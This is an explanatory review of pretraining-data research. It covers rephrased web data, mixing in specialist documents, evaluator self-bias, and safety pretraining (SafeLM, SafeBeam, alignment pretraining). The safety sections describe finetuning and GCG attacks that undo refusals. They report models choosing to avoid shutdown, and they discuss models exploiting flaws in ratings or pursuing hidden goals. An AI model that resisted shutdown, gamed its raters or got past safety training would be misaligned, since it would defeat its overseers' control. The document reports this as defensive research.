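Arcee AI, a company that releases open models, has used DatologyAI's data at a much larger scale. It trained its AFM-4.5B model on 7 trillion tokens that DatologyAI had curated, partly with BeyondWeb. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. DatologyAI curated all 17 trillion tokens of its training data.

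For the Trinity models, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion were web text made with methods that build on BeyondWeb, roughly 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. This shows that rephrasing works at industrial scale and that a customer was willing to rely on it. It is weaker evidence of how much the rephrasing helped, because the Trinity report attributes the models' benchmark results to the curation as a whole. Members of DatologyAI's team co-wrote that report.

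### Small collections of specialist documents

A hospital or law firm may want a model to learn from a small collection of its documents. The usual approach is to take a model that someone else has pretrained and finetune it on those documents. In March 2026, Christina Baek, Maini and others at DatologyAI coined the term "the finetuner's fallacy" for the belief that this is the cheapest option.

They tried mixing the specialist documents into pretraining and then finetuning on the same documents as usual. The number of times the model sees each document during pretraining is

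$$E = \frac{T\delta}{|D|},$$

where $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $\delta$ is the specialist share and $|D|$ is the size of the collection. If 5% of 200 billion tokens come from a collection of 300 million, the model reads 10 billion specialist tokens, which means going through the collection about 33 times.

So much repetition would normally make a model overfit, memorizing the documents and doing worse on new ones, but here the general text around them slowed this. A model that had already seen a music collection 33 times overfitted less during finetuning than one seeing it for the first time.

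The team tested early mixing on collections of music notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry text, each of about 300 million tokens. With early mixing, the model needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to reach the same final loss on music, 1.56 times fewer on proofs and 1.4 times fewer on chemistry. The loss itself improved by only 2% or less. On proofs, though, a 1B model trained this way beat a 3B model given the proofs only in finetuning.

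Early mixing can hurt when the collection is small. With 30 million tokens of music, pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and then making music 1% of the last 20 billion worked better. That late stage contains 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection. With a collection of 3 million tokens, the same stage would require 67 passes, and the model overfitted even with the late start. The best share also falls as training gets longer, from 10% below about 30 billion tokens to 2–5% at 200 billion.

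All this applies only to organisations that can pretrain their own models. The team estimate that pretraining a 1B model with the documents becomes cheaper than finetuning a 3B one after the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use, far more than many organisations will need.

### A company testing its own product

DatologyAI sells data curation, and it produced much of the evidence above. According to AI Engineer's *AI training-data curation*, DatologyAI's software runs in the customer's cloud, on data the customer already has or can obtain, and the company does not sell data. DatologyAI says it wants every company to be able to train its own custom model. It benefits commercially from findings that favour careful rewriting, or pretraining over finetuning.

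In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) criticised a similar conflict of interest at companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. Such a company has a financial reason to favour its customers. Even if it acts honestly, its experts may prefer answers like the ones they wrote for the training data.

To simulate this, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the experts at two rival companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers finetuned a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two finetuned models on about 800 new questions. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Both figures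 come from the same gap of 93 judgements, so they amount to one measurement. Language models are also only a rough substitute for human experts.

They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations train and evaluate models. DatologyAI's position is less troubling than Scale AI's because the company tested BeyondWeb on public benchmarks, and *BeyondWeb* discloses that the curation platform is the company's product. But DatologyAI still chose the competing datasets and how to run them, so its results need outside checks.

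### Independent comparisons

Outside research supports rephrasing in general but has not established how good BeyondWeb is. Kang and colleagues used prompts adapted from WRAP and found that models trained no faster on rephrased text alone than on ordinary web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, which makes it easier to improve on.

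Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, ran a harder test in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*. They rewrote pages from FineWeb-HQ, a filtered web corpus, and trained 1.2B-parameter models on equal parts rewritten and original text. They compared the results with both FineWeb-HQ and DCLM, the strongest ordinary corpus they tried. Scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, out of 100.

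| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, not rewritten | 11.8 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.8 |
| Summaries | 13.0 |
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| Continuations | 13.7 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| Tables | 14.8 |
| Maths problems | 15.3 |

Of the eight older prompts they tested, only the one for question-and-answer pairs clearly beat DCLM, but seven improved on FineWeb-HQ, the source corpus. Rewriting therefore helps, but a developer may gain as much by choosing a better corpus.

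Niklaus and colleagues list the summaries and continuations as BeyondWeb's methods. DatologyAI used these as simple comparisons in its experiments, and the full method easily beat them, so the Hugging Face results do not show how the full method would have done. The results still match BeyondWeb's findings that variety matters and that a large rewriter is unnecessary. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriters with more than 1 billion parameters brought little or no benefit with most prompts.

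Models trained on tables and question-and-answer pairs may score well partly because these formats resemble the benchmarks. The Hugging Face models trained on such text gained most in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and did worse than the DCLM model on two tests of everyday common sense. On one of them, HellaSwag, BeyondWeb also has no advantage over Nemotron-Synth. Hugging Face also has its own dataset to promote, FinePhrase, built from the formats that did best, though it has released the data and prompts for others to check.

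*RePro* (2025), a competing rephrasing method, provides the best evidence on whether the computing power used for rewriting would be better used for more training. Its developers gave an ordinary 1B model extra training that took as much computing power as all of their rewriting, which meant training on the best 28.8 billion tokens of real text four times. The model trained with rewritten text still did better in all five categories of task.

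## Building safety into pretraining

Developers usually make a language model safe after pretraining, by finetuning it to refuse harmful requests or by rewarding the answers people prefer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued that this is too late, because later training only hides the harmful patterns a model has already learned. Maini's earlier work on unlearning had shown how hard such patterns are to remove. The researchers compare a model to an onion, in which later training can peel away risks near the surface but not those the model absorbed early in pretraining.

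The paper came out in April 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS later that year. Maini, Goyal and Dylan Sam contributed equally, and Lipton and Kolter were among the co-authors. It is the fullest published statement of Maini's position on AI safety, though he wrote it with nine other people.

### Four changes to the training text

In the conference version, Maini and colleagues divide the method into four steps: filtering harmful text, rewriting it, adding examples of refusal, and tagging.

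To filter web pages, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample from 0 (safe) to 5 (harmful) and give a reason for each rating. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and gave the same scoring instructions to Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each page gets the higher of the two scores, because the researchers would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. A Llama model they tried as a scorer wrongly gave 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, partly because of "potential radiation exposure" from the sun.

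Discarding every page that scores above 0 would also remove a lot of history and science, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The method is similar to the one in "Rephrasing the Web", but the rewrites also explain what is harmful and why. They came in 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and the resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewrites are meant to keep the facts, but the opening of this one leaves out the date, the place and the number of victims.

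Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The Llama model then turned these conversations into articles like those on educational websites. The researchers call these articles moral education data.

The last step puts a special marker into harmful text, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length, and never into safe text. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the probability it gives the marker works as a running warning. A procedure called SafeBeam uses that warning while the model writes:

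1. It keeps several partial answers at once and extends each one by a token in several ways.
2. For each extended answer, it checks how likely the marker is to come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the answers the model considers most likely, and repeats.

### The SafeLM experiment

The researchers tested the method on SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They followed the training recipe for SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, and used educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and the Cosmopedia dataset. They then finetuned every version, including a baseline pretrained on unfiltered text, in nearly the same way on ordinary conversations and examples of refusal. The baseline is a fair comparison because it also had the usual safety training.

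The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. After the safety finetuning, all the versions refused almost all of these requests, so the researchers finetuned each model again on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and repeated the requests. Earlier research had found that even harmless finetuning like this can undo safety training.

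| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths finetuning | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest pages and rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tags, using SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is the paper's headline result, and both versions of the abstract give it (the main text has 8.3%). The abstract omits that both figures are for models after the maths finetuning and that the lower one requires SafeBeam. The changes to the training text alone reduce the rate to 20.0%, about half the baseline.

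Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the evidence is a five-point gap between two models. The ten-point drop after the rewrites were added better supports their view that a model should learn about harmful subjects in a careful setting.

They also say that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their own results it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the rewrites (10.2) or the refusals (8.5). They suggest that it helps the model internalize principles, but a model that had merely seen more examples of harmful requests going badly could score just as well.

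The test scores rule out a large loss in ability, though several of the tests are too hard for a model this small to reveal much. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and the four versions tested scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. On GSM8K, the version with refusals and moral education scored 4.7%, compared with 7.0% for the baseline.

A safer model can also become useless by refusing too much. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, safety pretraining did not increase refusals, and the answers were more helpful. But the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

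### What remains after harmless finetuning

The most useful criticism of the experiment came from a reader called Baram, in a comment on Roger Dearnaley's LessWrong forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025). Baram listed the attack success rates at each stage, taken from a chart in the paper.

| Model | After pretraining | After safety finetuning | After maths finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
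| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The paper calls the rise after maths finetuning marginal for the safety-pretrained models. Baram called this "flat-out deceptive", because the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0% without SafeBeam and from zero to 8.3% with it. By Baram's calculation, the three models returned to 88%, 80% and 72% of the rates they had had after pretraining. Safety pretraining mostly lowered the rate the models returned to, and did much less to prevent the return.

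Dearnaley agreed that the wording was debatable but replied that the safety-pretrained model was safer at every stage. Both points hold, and the numbers support the onion argument better than the paper's wording does. If finetuning wears off and the model falls back towards what it learned in pretraining, pretraining matters a great deal. The percentages of return are rough because the first column comes from a different test. A freshly pretrained model does not yet follow instructions, so this test has it complete the opening of a harmful text.

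The table also suggests that the tags do little without SafeBeam. The middle row probably shows the tagged model generating text normally, and its final rate of 23.0% is no better than the untagged version's 20.0%.

Tagging worked better when it started in pretraining. When the researchers added tags to an ordinary pretrained model only during finetuning, the attack success rate after the maths finetuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they added tags during pretraining. Finetuning uses far less text, so part of that difference may come from the number of tagged examples rather than the timing.

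### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues, including Maini, trained the same kind of 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. For three models, they introduced the rewrites, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

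They then ran the three tests from the SafeLM paper and added a fourth, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety finetuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths finetuning | About 20% | 0% |
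| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to introduce safety training therefore seems to depend on how the model generates text, so the abstract's summary that earlier is generally better is too simple. With SafeBeam, an early start usually helps, plausibly because the model has longer to learn which text the tag goes with. In support of this, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags had been there from the beginning. With ordinary generation, it seems better to let the model learn general language and facts first. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that safety examples given too early may teach shallow rules.

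Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining also means the model sees more of it in total. The researchers acknowledge this but note that more data did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. A fairer test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training.

Starting earlier did not make the model refuse more harmless requests in ordinary generation. With SafeBeam, starting earlier slightly increased these refusals, but a larger share of the model's answers were helpful. A developer's choice of starting point depends on whether the product will use SafeBeam, which takes more computing than ordinary generation because it follows several answers at once.

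Filtering alone, the fourth setting, may still suit the narrower purpose of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Sam and colleagues mention research that removed text on biological risks for this reason. SafeLM, by contrast, is meant to learn about harmful subjects but refuse to help.

### Earlier and parallel work

Before SafeLM, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues proposed putting human preferences into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored the training text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to write text conditional on the score, so that a user could ask for the preferred kind. According to Maini and colleagues, this produced less toxic text than finetuning did, in models of roughly 100 million parameters. SafeLM's tags apply much the same principle to a model about 17 times larger, and SafeLM adds the rewriting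 and refusals.

In *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* (2026), a later history of the idea, Dearnaley counts *Safety Pretraining* as the second academic paper directly on the subject, 26 months after Korbak's. Dearnaley's third is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, who studied a different kind of text, what people write about AI. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might behave treacherously when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

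To test this, they pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, or badly, in high-stakes situations. The models then answered questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding the documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. The researchers wrote the documents to match these questions, so the better test is a second set of questions for which they wrote no documents. On those, the documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour made no difference.

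The benefit persisted after later training. After identical finetuning, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which is similar to the SafeLM explanation of why filtering alone failed.

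*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that making each document safe may not be enough, because a model might combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous. It proposes inserting short comments throughout the pretraining text that assess the safety of what came before. In 1.7-billion-parameter models, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including those that finetune the model.

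Some commercial developers now use related methods. Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents that reflect its written principles for them, in addition to ordinary finetuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* pointed out that the documents are used in a finetuning stage before reinforcement learning. This is later than in Maini's method, and the similarity between the methods is not evidence that Anthropic adopted his work.

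### Does it solve inner alignment?

Dearnaley's 2025 post made a much larger claim for the SafeLM paper. The post's title asked whether inner alignment, the problem of making sure a model acquires the goals its training was meant to instil, was now solved. Dearnaley reworded the title after a commenter objected to the exaggeration.

Dearnaley argues that a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high ratings will find and exploit any flaw in the ratings, and that a more capable model will find more flaws. Pretraining has no rater to deceive, because the model learns to imitate text. If 99% of the behaviour in that text is good, Dearnaley expects roughly 99% of the model's behaviour to be good. Aligning a model would then be a matter of curating its data, and other checks could deal with the remaining failures.

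Steven Byrnes replied that this works only if developers can do without reinforcement learning altogether. He expects them to need it for more capable systems, such as an AI that could found a company and run it for years without help. Dearnaley proposed labelling examples of good and bad behaviour and pretraining on those instead. Byrnes answered that nobody can collect examples of a business plan that no one has thought of yet.

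Seth Herd raised the separate concern that even if a model starts with good values, an agent built on it will keep learning and may reinterpret those values or form new goals. Another commenter questioned the link between training text and behaviour, since a small amount of planted text can have an outsized effect on a model, and prompting it to act as an agent already takes it far from most of its pretraining text.

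These objections are stronger than Dearnaley's case, at least for SafeLM. Its experiments count how often a small model gives a harmful answer to a single request. They do not test for hidden goals or involve an agent working over a long period. A model could refuse every request and still pursue aims its developers never intended, because the test measures whether a user can misuse it. Tice and colleagues test for such aims more directly with questions about shutdown and deception, but picking one of two written options is very different from acting on a goal.

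The SafeLM paper presents safety pretraining as a foundation for responsible development and does not itself claim to have solved inner alignment. Its experiments still include the usual safety finetuning. None of the replies to Dearnaley's post is identifiably from Maini or his co-authors.
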